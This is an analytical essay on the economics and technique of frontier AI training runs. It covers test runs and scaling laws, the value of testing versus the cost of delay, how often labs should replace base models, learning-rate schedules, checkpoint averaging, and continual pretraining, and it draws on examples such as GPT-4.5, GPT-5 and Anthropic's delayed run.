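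OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Even a $1 billion final run would be 2% of the 2026 budget. A lab with this much other work can easily keep its chips busy if it delays a large run by a few weeks.

### From small experiments to a test run

Testing usually starts with runs that use very little compute. A researcher testing a new architecture or dataset trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their errors on text that neither was trained on. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, because a change that improves a small model may not help a large one.

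The next step is to fit a scaling law to the results. For a given recipe, more compute removes part of the model's error, and that part tends to fall by a constant percentage each time compute C rises tenfold:

removable error = A × C^(−α)

This is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and the researcher can extend it to the size of the planned run. The table uses invented numbers to show how that might look for two recipes.

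| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable error, recipe A | Removable error, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 1.020 |
| 10^21 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| 10^22 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| 10^23 | 0.729 | 0.719 |
| 5×10^25 (predicted) | 0.549 | 0.525 |

Recipe A does better at the two smallest sizes, and a lab that tested only those might choose it. But B's error falls by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 10% for A, so B overtakes A just below 10^22 FLOP. At the size of the $100 million example, A would need about 2.6 times as much compute to match B.

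At the same price per FLOP, the tests in the table would cost between $200 and $200,000 each. Extending the line to the final run is the weak point, because the largest test uses only a five-hundredth of the final compute and the case for B depends on a one-percentage-point difference in how fast the errors fall. Random variation between runs could easily hide or create a difference that small.

A test run reduces that risk. The lab trains one much larger model with the complete recipe, perhaps using a tenth of the final compute, and checks whether its error matches the predicted trend. If it does, the lab has to rely on the trend for only one more tenfold increase in compute. If the error is too high, the recipe or the software probably has a fault, which researchers can look for before the expensive run begins. A test run also shows whether improvements still work together. Gundlach and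 colleagues found that their benefits often overlap, so testing each one alone can make a recipe look much better than it is.

xAI may have done too little of this work before Grok 4. It pretrained the model on more data than any earlier model had used, but testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". That is an outsider's opinion, and xAI was also newer to the field than its rivals.

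### What is a test worth?

Suppose a $100 million run will produce a model worth $180 million if the recipe is good and $20 million if it is bad. These numbers are invented. The lab thinks there is a 60% chance that the recipe is good. If it starts the run now, its expected profit is

0.6 × $180 million + 0.4 × $20 million − $100 million = $16 million

The profit is positive, so a simple rule would be to go ahead. But suppose a $10 million test would show for certain whether the recipe is good. The lab would then do the run only if the recipe passed, and its expected profit would be

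0.6 × ($180 million − $100 million) − $10 million = $38 million

The test costs $10 million and removes a 40% chance of losing $80 million, so it raises the expected profit by $22 million. It is worth doing unless the delay costs the lab more than that.

How much the test is worth depends on how unsure the lab is.

| Chance that the recipe is good | Best expected profit without the test | Expected profit with the test | Gain from the test |
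|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 (no run) | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| 30% | $0 (no run) | $14 million | $14 million |
| 50% | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 60% | $16 million | $38 million | $22 million |
| 80% | $48 million | $54 million | $6 million |
| 90% | $64 million | $62 million | −$2 million |

A lab that is almost sure of its recipe should start training without a test. This probably applies to many mid-sized runs that reuse an earlier recipe. Tests are worth more before flagship runs, because a failed flagship run loses more money. Epoch AI suggests that labs with very large runs may stick to proven recipes for the same reason.

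Real tests are imperfect. Suppose this one catches 80% of bad recipes and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The expected profit falls from $38 million to about $27 million, which is still $11 million more than without a test. If the test never rejected a good recipe, it would cover its cost by catching only 31% of the bad ones. But the example understates the value of a test in one way, because a lab that finds a flaw can often repair the recipe instead of giving up the run.

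The lab could also use the start of the run as the test. If it could tell from the first $10 million of training whether the recipe was good, it could start at once and abandon a bad run at that point. Its expected profit would be $44 million, more than with a separate test. This works only for flaws that show up early. If the lab abandons the run, a large cluster also loses its planned work, though a lab with a long list of experiments could soon find another use for it.

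The general idea comes from the economics of investment. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel studied a firm that can build a project at any time but can't get its money back afterwards. The project's value changes at random. If the firm invests today, it gives up the chance to see how the value changes and avoid a loss, so it shouldn't invest when the project is worth only slightly more than it costs. In their simulations, it was often best to wait until the project was worth twice its cost.

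Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gives a simple version in which the cost I is fixed. The firm should invest once the project's value reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the interest rate, σ is how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the share of that value the firm loses by waiting a year. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, then β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

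AI models lose value much faster than that, because rivals soon match them. If a year's wait reduced the project's value by 50%, the firm should invest once the project is worth only 1.04 times its cost. If the value also fluctuated by 50% a year, the threshold would be 1.27 times. So the rule of waiting until a project is worth twice its cost doesn't carry over to training runs, and waiting for uncertainty to clear is seldom worth much to an AI lab. A test can still be valuable, because it provides information in days or weeks and the lab chooses what to find out.

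The delay also makes the run slightly cheaper. At the combined rate of progress of 0.71 a year from the previous section, a month of testing lowers the cost of a $100 million run by about $6 million, which covers more than half the cost of the test.

### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest chat model at its release in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). Some of the people who built it later discussed the work in a recorded conversation. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* covers most of that conversation in machine-made notes with quotations.

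The project took about two years. When it began, OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming, and the team aimed for a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. They worked on the recipe for about a year before training started, and ran several very large tests. They introduced changes in a planned order and used scaling studies to check that each gain persisted as the models grew. For the last six to nine months, the researchers designing the model and the engineers responsible for the cluster worked closely together so that the architecture would suit the machines.

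Epoch AI thinks the final run probably lasted from May to September 2024, so the preparation took more than twice as long as the run. Much of the preparation may not have delayed the run, because the team couldn't start the run until the cluster was ready.

The team started before it had solved everything. One member said OpenAI almost always launches a run with "a lot of unresolved issues", and described a balance between fixing problems first and not delaying the run "unreasonably". The worked example involves the same choice, but the team had to make it for many separate problems, each with its own odds and its own downside to delaying the run.

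Chips and other equipment failed often early in the run and became more reliable later. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, recalled that the estimated time to completion on the team's status tracker started at about two years. The estimate fell as engineers fixed faults during training. A lab that trusted the first estimate might have made the mistake of stopping and starting again later.

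One set of faults had symptoms that seemed unrelated. The team voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, an open-source library that many labs use to build models. OpenAI's code used a part of the function that most users never use. Once an engineer found the faulty line, a single fix cleared up all the symptoms.

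The team also made some changes during the run that weren't repairs, and a few helped more than they had expected. So the recipe wasn't completely settled when training began, although the architecture presumably was.

GPT-4.5's training run succeeded technically, but the model did less well as a product. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Kantrowitz just before the release that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

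A scaling law predicts a model's error on unseen text, but not whether customers will pay many times GPT-4o's price for a model with a lower error. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI's tests could give it good reason to think the recipe would work, but they couldn't confirm that a model from a good recipe would be worth $180 million. The GPT-4.5 team found it hard to guess how people would react, and said that users liked the model much more than the team had expected.

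### Problems that appear only at full scale

Some faults are so rare that a small test will probably miss them. Suppose a fault occurs about once in every million chip-hours. A week-long test on 1,000 chips uses 168,000 chip-hours and has only a 15% chance of detecting it. The $100 million run uses 40 million chip-hours and would encounter it about 40 times, or once every two days. A $10 million test pays for four million chip-hours and would almost certainly reveal it.

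Other problems depend on how many chips work together. Twenty thousand chips exchanging results can overload a network that handled 2,000 without trouble. OpenAI linked more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5 because no single cluster was large enough. A test inside one cluster couldn't have shown how the link would behave under full load.

Model size and the amount of data matter too. OpenAI's team was surprised by how differently parts of GPT-4.5 scaled, even after a year of scaling studies. The team also said data had begun to limit its best models more than compute did. A test run with a tenth of the data may never run short of good text, so its results can make a full-sized run look more promising than it is.

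A lab therefore has to choose between a long test on some of its chips and a short test on all of them. With four million chip-hours, it can run 2,000 chips for 12 weeks or all 20,000 for about eight days. The long test can reveal problems that build up slowly during training, while the short one puts the whole cluster under load. If the final run has to wait for the result, and either test would add $22 million to the expected profit, the eight-day test is worth doing as long as delay costs less than about $2.6 million a day. The 12-week test is worth doing only if delay costs less than about $260,000 a day. A lab can avoid most of that cost by running the long test while its new cluster is still under construction, as OpenAI could with GPT-4.5, and the short one in the days after the cluster opens.

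## What does delay cost?

Testing takes time, and how much each day of delay hurts a leading lab depends on whether a rival releases first, how the lab uses its chips in the meantime, and how much it spends serving an older model.

### Losing a race

A lab may release a model earlier than it would otherwise because it fears that a rival will release one first. Economists call this pre-emption. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyzed its effects on a market with two firms.

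This version for AI labs uses invented numbers. Two labs can each train the same new model, and training gets cheaper the longer they wait. A lab earns an extra $20 million for every month it alone has the model. The second lab to release does best to wait until month 12, no matter when the first one does.

| First lab releases in | Extra sales | Extra training cost | Advantage over the second lab |
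|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Month 10 | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Month 8 | $80 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Month 6 | $120 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| Month 4 | $160 million | $160 million | $0 |

If the labs could commit to release dates, one would choose month 8 and finish $40 million ahead. But if it only plans to release in month 8, the other lab can release slightly earlier and take nearly all of that $40 million. The first lab would then do better to release earlier still, and so on back to month 4, when releasing first is worth no more than releasing second. Competition therefore moves the first release four months earlier, and more expensive training uses up the winner's whole advantage.

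This result holds only for two firms that can watch each other and respond immediately. AI labs keep their training schedules secret. Hoppe's (2002) survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, reports that uncertainty about a rival's abilities tends to slow the race. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that the first mover's advantage doesn't always disappear when there are more than two firms. If being first is worth little, two firms may both wait until a later date that suits them better.

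The firm that releases second can even earn more. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a product that improves the longer firms develop it. One firm may release a basic version early while the other keeps working, releases a better one and earns more in the long run. Hoppe describes later work in which the second firm earns more only if development is expensive, as it is in AI. The second firm can also learn from the first whether an idea works.

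The evidence from other industries is mixed. Golder and Tellis, whose work Hoppe cites, studied 50 markets and found that late entrants did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. But US newspapers in the 1960s were less likely to adopt offset presses if their only local competitor had closed, which suggests that competition sped up adoption.

AI companies depend heavily on recent models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and that no leading lab has stayed ahead for long. The 80% figure overstates what a delay would cost, since many customers would have kept paying for the older models if Anthropic hadn't replaced them.

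Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 may be a better guide to the cost of delay. Revenue grew 45%, to $16.8 billion, after growing about 145% the quarter before. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', but also mentions a possible summer lull and customers' concerns about data retention. If weaker models took ten percentage points off growth, which is only a guess, they cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in sales, or $13 million a day. Even the eight-day test in the invented example would then be too slow, since it pays only if delay costs less than about $2.6 million a day. However, Anthropic was short of chips, so it might not have been able to serve all the customers that a better model would have attracted.

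Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to strengthen safety and security, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading US labs are often only a few months apart. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic had already warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

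Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date and the company kept releasing products on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. A lab with a good base model can keep selling improved versions for a while, so it would notice a late pretraining run only when those improvements ran out. A lab loses ground sooner if it holds back a finished model. Amodei wrote that by keeping Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

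### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller

Time pressure can also change what kind of run a lab does. Each generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI did more post-training because of new reinforcement-learning methods, but it could also have applied those methods to GPT-4.5 or pretrained a larger model first.

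Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time to do extensive post-training on a bigger model. In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt many tasks, and a bigger model needs more chips and time for each attempt. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments to get the methods working at that size, and more high-quality tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI took a smaller model and extended its post-training as far as it could.

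According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year in the hope of a much bigger and better model. If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", given that OpenAI also had to serve customers and run experiments.

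A year's wait would have been expensive even if few customers had left. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that the company's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion. Losing a tenth of that would have cost $1.3 billion. Three months on 250,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour would have added roughly $1.4 billion.

Limited serving capacity is another plausible explanation, besides market pressure. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argued that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough racks with a large shared memory, which Nesov expected in mid to late 2026. Epoch AI accepts that the cost of serving a larger model may have mattered, but notes that OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one, though that would have taken even longer. These accounts all come from outsiders, and they are compatible,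 since OpenAI could have been short of time, training chips and serving capacity at once.

ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in early 2026, short of the billion OpenAI had reportedly aimed for by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* relays a claim that GPT-5 caused the shortfall and that the "warmer" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 revived growth. If users disliked the model's manner, a bigger base model might not have helped, and OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem within a few months.

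### Chips the lab has already paid for

Under the usual estimates of progress, delaying a three-month, $100 million run by three months cuts its cost to about $70 million. A lab that has already committed to paying for the chips benefits only if it has other work for them. Leaving 20,000 chips idle for three months at $2.50 an hour each would waste about $110 million, far more than the $30 million saved. To break even, the lab would have to get at least $80 million of value from the chips while it waited, or 73% of what it pays for them. The working guess assumes slower progress, so the delay would save only $16 million and the lab would need to recover about 85%.

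Anthropic rents chips under contracts it can't cancel, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). But it earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, so it could easily have put the chips to work earning 73% of their rent. A company without enough customers of its own can lease out its chips, as SpaceX does to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month once all of them are delivered, according to Tom's Hardware.

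Chips that a lab owns also lose value as better ones appear. At $26,000 each, 20,000 H100s cost $520 million. If new chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, the old ones should lose about a quarter of their value in a year, including roughly $13 million in the first month. In 2026 the shortage of chips outweighed this, and rents for old chips rose for most of the year. The change in value is the same whether the lab uses the chips that month to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Depreciation is therefore a reason to keep chips busy, and it favours training only when the lab has no better use for them.

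Anthropic could have more computing capacity than it needs for paid work fairly soon. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic has warned that its margins may shrink as hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it. While chips are plentiful, a training run displaces little paid work, and postponing one wastes capacity. Anthropic could shed some of the excess, since either side can cancel the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027.

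### The cost of serving an outdated model

Delay also costs a lab money each time a customer uses its old model, if a newly trained one could do the same work for less. After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, AI governance researcher Aaron Scher argued that this saving alone could justify training a new base model every two to six months.

Scher started from an estimate that the cost of serving a model at a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, or by half every 3.6 months, though he thought a threefold fall a year was also reasonable. Training a model near the frontier cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while the largest developers were spending billions a year on serving. Even a modest percentage saving on serving could therefore pay for a training run.

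His example was GPT-5.1, which was OpenAI's newest model for only one month before GPT-5.2 replaced it. He supposed that OpenAI spent $6 billion a year on serving models and that half of this, or $250 million a month, went on its main model. If GPT-5.1 was a new, smaller model that cost 40% less to serve than GPT-5, OpenAI would have saved $100 million that month. Training it would then have been worthwhile if it added less than $100 million to OpenAI's costs, even though OpenAI was about to replace it.

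The $6 billion was a fair guess, since Jacobs reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and most of that was probably serving. The 40% is about right if costs fall tenfold a year, which would cut them by 46% in the 14 weeks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If they fall threefold a year, the cut would be 25% and the month's saving would be $63 million. Scher had no inside information about whether GPT-5.1 had a new base model, and said he had low confidence in the overall argument.

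### How often to replace the base model

The argument leads to a simple rule. Suppose a lab's serving bill is c a year just after it has replaced its base model, and replacing the model costs K. The cost of doing the same work with the latest methods falls at a continuous rate g. After t years, the lab is overspending at a rate of about c × g × t a year, because its model is that far out of date. If it replaces the model every T years, the overspending in each interval adds up to cgT²/2. Adding K and dividing by T gives the average yearly cost:

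K/T + cgT/2

Replacing the model more often increases the first term, and replacing it less often increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

−K/T² + cg/2 = 0, so T = √(2K/(cg))

Businesses use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. The best wait between models grows with the square root of the training cost, so a lab whose training costs quadruple should wait only twice as long.

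The table sets c at $3 billion, the main model's share in Scher's example. Anthropic spent a similar amount, $2.38 billion, on serving customers in the first half of 2026, though that was spread over several models.

| Yearly fall in serving costs | K = $100 million | K = $500 million | K = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.0 months | 4.6 months | 6.5 months |
| 3× | 3.0 months | 6.6 months | 9.3 months |
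| 1.5× | 4.9 months | 10.9 months | 15.4 months |

At the top left, the lab would release a new base model every two months, which is faster than it could train them one at a time. With three-month runs, it would always have at least one in progress and often two. A lab that found this impractical and released a model every four months instead would pay 25% more on the two terms combined, or about $290 million a year. A well-funded lab might accept that loss to keep its researchers on one project at a time.

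The rule assumes that demand grows fast enough to bring the bill back up to c by each replacement. If demand stayed flat while unit costs fell tenfold, the bill would be $300 million after a year, and the interval would grow from two months to 6.5. So far, demand has grown faster than unit costs have fallen. OpenAI's cost of revenue nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's serving costs more than doubled in the year to the first half of 2026.

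The formula also approximates the overspending as linear, which is accurate only for short intervals. For the 4.6-month case, the exact answer is 3.6 months if demand grows steadily and 6.9 months if it jumps only when a new model comes out. For the two-month case, the answers are 1.8 and 2.4 months, respectively.

A chip shortage makes training more expensive, because each chip used for training could have served customers, but it also makes each chip saved in serving more valuable. These effects pull the best interval between training runs in opposite directions. If the shortage doubles both K and c, the interval stays the same.

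### Does a cheaper model need a new base?

The rate g should include only savings that require a new base model, just as the waiting formula should include only training methods that a lab can't add later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

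A lab could have got some of this without pretraining anything. Newer chips and better serving software make an existing model cheaper to serve. The software can, for example, compress the data the model stores about each conversation. Post-training can teach a model to reason in fewer words, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Distillation does require training a smaller model, but that usually costs much less than training a new flagship.

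In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices for a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. To try to isolate the contribution of better methods, they looked only at open models, which reduces the effect of competition on prices, and removed the fall in hardware costs. That left a fall of about 3× a year. Tadepalli cautions that the estimate comes from a small sample of open models over a short period. The 3× also includes better post-training and serving software, so the part that needs a new base model must be smaller.

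One reply to Scher made this objection, arguing that the measured savings are mostly on benchmarks, where post-training and mid-training on synthetic data help a lot. A lab that already has a base model of about the right size, perhaps from yearly pretraining, can improve that model instead of starting again. The reply also pointed out that moving from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks had made models cheaper to serve in 2025 and 2026, but that a lab gets that gain only once.

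Recent price cuts are consistent with this objection but don't prove it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency. Anthropic didn't say whether Opus 5.5 had a new base model.

Other objections concern K, which includes more than the price of the chips. Researchers have to prepare the run, and a lab that is always training a new base model may struggle to concentrate on anything else. Scher acknowledged both problems and thought they would make the best interval longer without undermining the argument. If staff time and distraction add $100 million to the cost of a $100 million run, the best interval rises from two months to 2.9 months.

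Replacing the base model can also make the product worse. Developers tune a released model carefully at every stage, and much of that tuning may not carry over to a new base, so they have to find and fix the new model's weaknesses. The existing base model may be unusually good, because the lab chose it after many experiments and test runs. Another reply to Scher suggested that a single new attempt might well fail to beat a lab's best model from nine months earlier, even with better methods, but would probably beat one from 18 or 27 months earlier. If only one new base model in three were good enough to release, the lab would pay for three runs per replacement, and a two-month interval would become 3.5 months.

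Together, these objections could easily lengthen Scher's estimate of two to six months. If staff, repeated post-training and failed attempts bring K to $500 million, and a new base model is needed for only a 1.5× yearly saving, the rule gives 10.9 months, close to the yearly pretraining that Scher's critic had in mind.

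## Could a lab keep training one model without stopping?

Under Scher's rule, a lab replaces its base model every few months to a year, training each replacement from scratch. A lab that could keep improving one model indefinitely would never have to choose when to start again. The software seems to allow this, since a run can resume from any checkpoint. But developers usually plan a run for a particular length, and that length affects the training almost from the first day.

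### Why a run has a planned end

At each training step, the software measures the model's error on a batch of text and makes small changes to the parameters to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of these changes. Developers start with a high rate because the model learns slowly at a low one. But each batch pulls the parameters in a slightly different direction, and at a high rate they overshoot, so developers finish with a low rate to let them settle.

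The standard way to do this is the cosine schedule. After a short warm-up, the learning rate at step t of a run planned for T steps is roughly

rate = peak × ½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Under this schedule, the learning rate falls from its peak to about zero at step T. Because T is in the formula, the planned length affects the rate at every step, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. Halfway through a run, the rate is 50% of its peak, but at the same step in a run planned to be twice as long, it is still 85%. In *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization*, Apte, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 772 million parameters using both planned lengths. After 31 billion tokens of the same data, the model whose run was due to end there was much better than the one whose run was due to last twice as long.

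Extending a finished run doesn't work well either. By the end, the learning rate is too low for the model to learn much, and raising it again undoes some of the gains from lowering it. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that runs resumed after a cosine schedule has ended do worse than runs planned for the full length.

Developers also choose a model's size to suit a planned amount of compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer gets the most from a fixed compute budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The $100 million example uses 5×10^25 FLOP, which at the usual six operations per parameter per token means about 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. A lab with four times the compute would want a model twice as large, so it would waste some of that compute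 if it kept training the smaller one. This is not a strict limit, because labs often train smaller models for much longer than the rule suggests to make them cheaper to serve.

### Holding the learning rate steady

Warmup-stable-decay is a popular alternative to the cosine schedule. The lab raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run, and lowers it only when it wants a finished model. It also keeps a checkpoint from just before the decay. If more data or chips become available, it can return to that checkpoint and resume training at the full rate. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) says the Japanese model's developers chose this schedule because the amount of training data might change.

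*Survey of Optimizers* explains the method by comparing training to travel along a river valley. At a steady, high learning rate, the model makes progress along the valley but bounces between its steep sides. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing and lets the model settle on the valley floor. A model in the steady phase has therefore learned more than its test scores show, and a fairly short decay in the rate is enough to raise them.

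In a small-scale test by the LLM-jp-4 team, a 100,000-step run that lowered the learning rate over its last 20,000 steps ended with a lower error than a cosine run. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, found that a decay over the last 20% of the run exactly matched cosine, while a 10% decay ended with an error 3.5% higher and a 30% decay with one 1.5% higher. The 10% decay also did worse than no decay, an odd result that suggests some of these differences are noise. The schedule also works at large scale. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens and lowered the rate 100-fold over the last 5 trillion, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

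Suppose a lab wants to release models trained on 10, 20 and 30 trillion tokens, and each needs a decay over the last fifth of its training. Three separate runs would process 60 trillion tokens. With a shared steady phase, the lab would process 24 trillion tokens at the full rate and another 2, 4 and 6 trillion in the three decays. The total would be 36 trillion, 40% less than the separate runs. Training only the last model would take 30 trillion, so the two earlier releases would add 6 trillion.

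### Averaging checkpoints

A lab may also be able to skip the decays by averaging the parameters of checkpoints from the steady phase. These checkpoints lie on different sides of the valley, so their average should be closer to the floor. *WSM* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that averaging approximates the effect of a lower learning rate. Averaging requires storage for extra copies of the model but very little computation.

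Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anytime Pretraining* on models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. They held the learning rate constant and kept a running average that gave the most weight to recent steps. At several points they compared this average with a separate cosine run tuned to end there. They picked the settings that worked best at four times the Chinchilla amount of data and kept them for the rest of the run. Up to 32 times the Chinchilla amount, the smaller model's loss was at most 0.0051 higher than with cosine. That is a difference of about half a percent in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The larger model, trained to 16 times the Chinchilla amount, did slightly better than cosine.

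Apte and colleagues built averaging into the optimiser, the procedure that calculates each update. Their method matched cosine runs that used AdamW, the usual optimiser, but its perplexity was about 3% worse than in cosine runs that used NorMuon, a newer optimiser. A lab would compare the method with the best optimiser available, so not knowing when a run will end still means a slightly worse model.

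The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared two branches of one run, each trained on another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one with a decay. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch matched the decayed model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia used averages to judge that model's quality during the constant-rate phase without trial decays. But Nvidia still lowered the rate over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens, and then chose an average as the final base model.

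Averaging checkpoints seems to help less once the learning rate has fallen. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried 22 averages of checkpoints from the end of training and found only small gains in German. This fits the valley comparison, because the model has mostly stopped bouncing by then.

### Learning new data without forgetting the old

A lab that trained one model for years would also have to add new data. Neural networks tend to forget old text when trained on new text, because the updates change parameters the model used for the old text.

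Caccia, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied an early version of this problem in *On Anytime Learning at Macroscale*. Data arrive in batches, and the developer decides how many to collect before training. They split a set of 50,000 small images into 100 batches. Training after every two batches gave the best model near the start, but not later. Waiting for all 100 gave the best final model, but no usable model before then. Training after every ten gave the lowest total error over the whole period.

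They also trained language models on several batches of text, either one after another or all together, with the same total compute. With four batches, training in sequence raised perplexity by 0.9% for a small model and 5.8% for a large one. All the batches came from the same sources, so the gap wasn't due to changes in the data. The models went over each batch several times before moving on, which probably widened the gap.

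The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old data in with the new. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested it in *TiC-LM* on web pages collected between May 2013 and July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first month's pages and then updated it 113 times, once for each later collection. At each update they rewarmed the model, raising the learning rate and then lowering it again. The best peak rate was about a thirtieth of the original one. In their best recipe, the peaks also fell over the years, and half of each update's tokens came from earlier months.

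They compared this model with a series of seven models trained from scratch, roughly one every two years. The updated model predicted old pages about as well as the series and current pages better. It was trained on 440 billion tokens instead of 1.16 trillion, which took 2.6 times less compute. Without replay or falling peaks, it forgot a good deal, with perplexity about 9% higher on old pages.

The compute saved depends on how many models a lab wants. The last of the seven models trained from scratch used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model, and scored 50.6 on a set of general tests, compared with 49.3 for the updated model. A lab that needed only one up-to-date model in July 2024 would have done better to train it from scratch. Two such runs would have used as much compute as all the updates, so continuing saves compute only if a lab wants about three or more models.

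Replay also doesn't suit every subject. It helped the model predict documentation for NumPy, an older software library, but made its predictions worse for PyTorch, a newer one, because many of the replayed pages predated PyTorch's release. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a method for scheduling flashcards to choose which examples to repeat and when. Compared with training on new data alone, this recovered 5 to 37 percentage points of lost accuracy on old knowledge.

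Even with replay, a model that has already had a lot of training gains less from more. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, did more than 450 runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on D₁ tokens of general text, and then either trained it on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics or enlarged it and continued with general text. This equation fitted the final error best:

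error = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A, E and the αs are positive constants. Increasing D₁ lowers the error at the start of the second stage, but it brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each additional token helps less. The pattern held in runs that used replay and in runs that started from a steady-phase checkpoint.

*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that continuous training can match the accuracy of retraining from scratch in half the time if the developer keeps all the old data and adjusts the training to keep the network adaptable. However, it also cites a 2020 finding by Ash and Adams that networks trained further on the same kind of data end up less accurate than networks trained from scratch.

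### Making the model bigger

A lab that keeps one model might also want to enlarge it. Developers can copy layers to make a model deeper, or add parameters to each layer to make it wider, and then continue training. This can save compute because a small model uses less per token. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which developers train a model with at most one layer for 80% of the steps, and then make it as much as 60 times deeper. The early steps use so little compute that the whole run takes only about 20% of the usual amount.

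The enlarged model also has to be as good as one that was large from the start, and the evidence for this is mixed. In 2021, Caccia and colleagues tried several ways to grow models as data arrived. With the same compute, models that started small and grew usually did worse than models of a fixed, intermediate size. The researchers recommended starting with the largest model that fits in memory.

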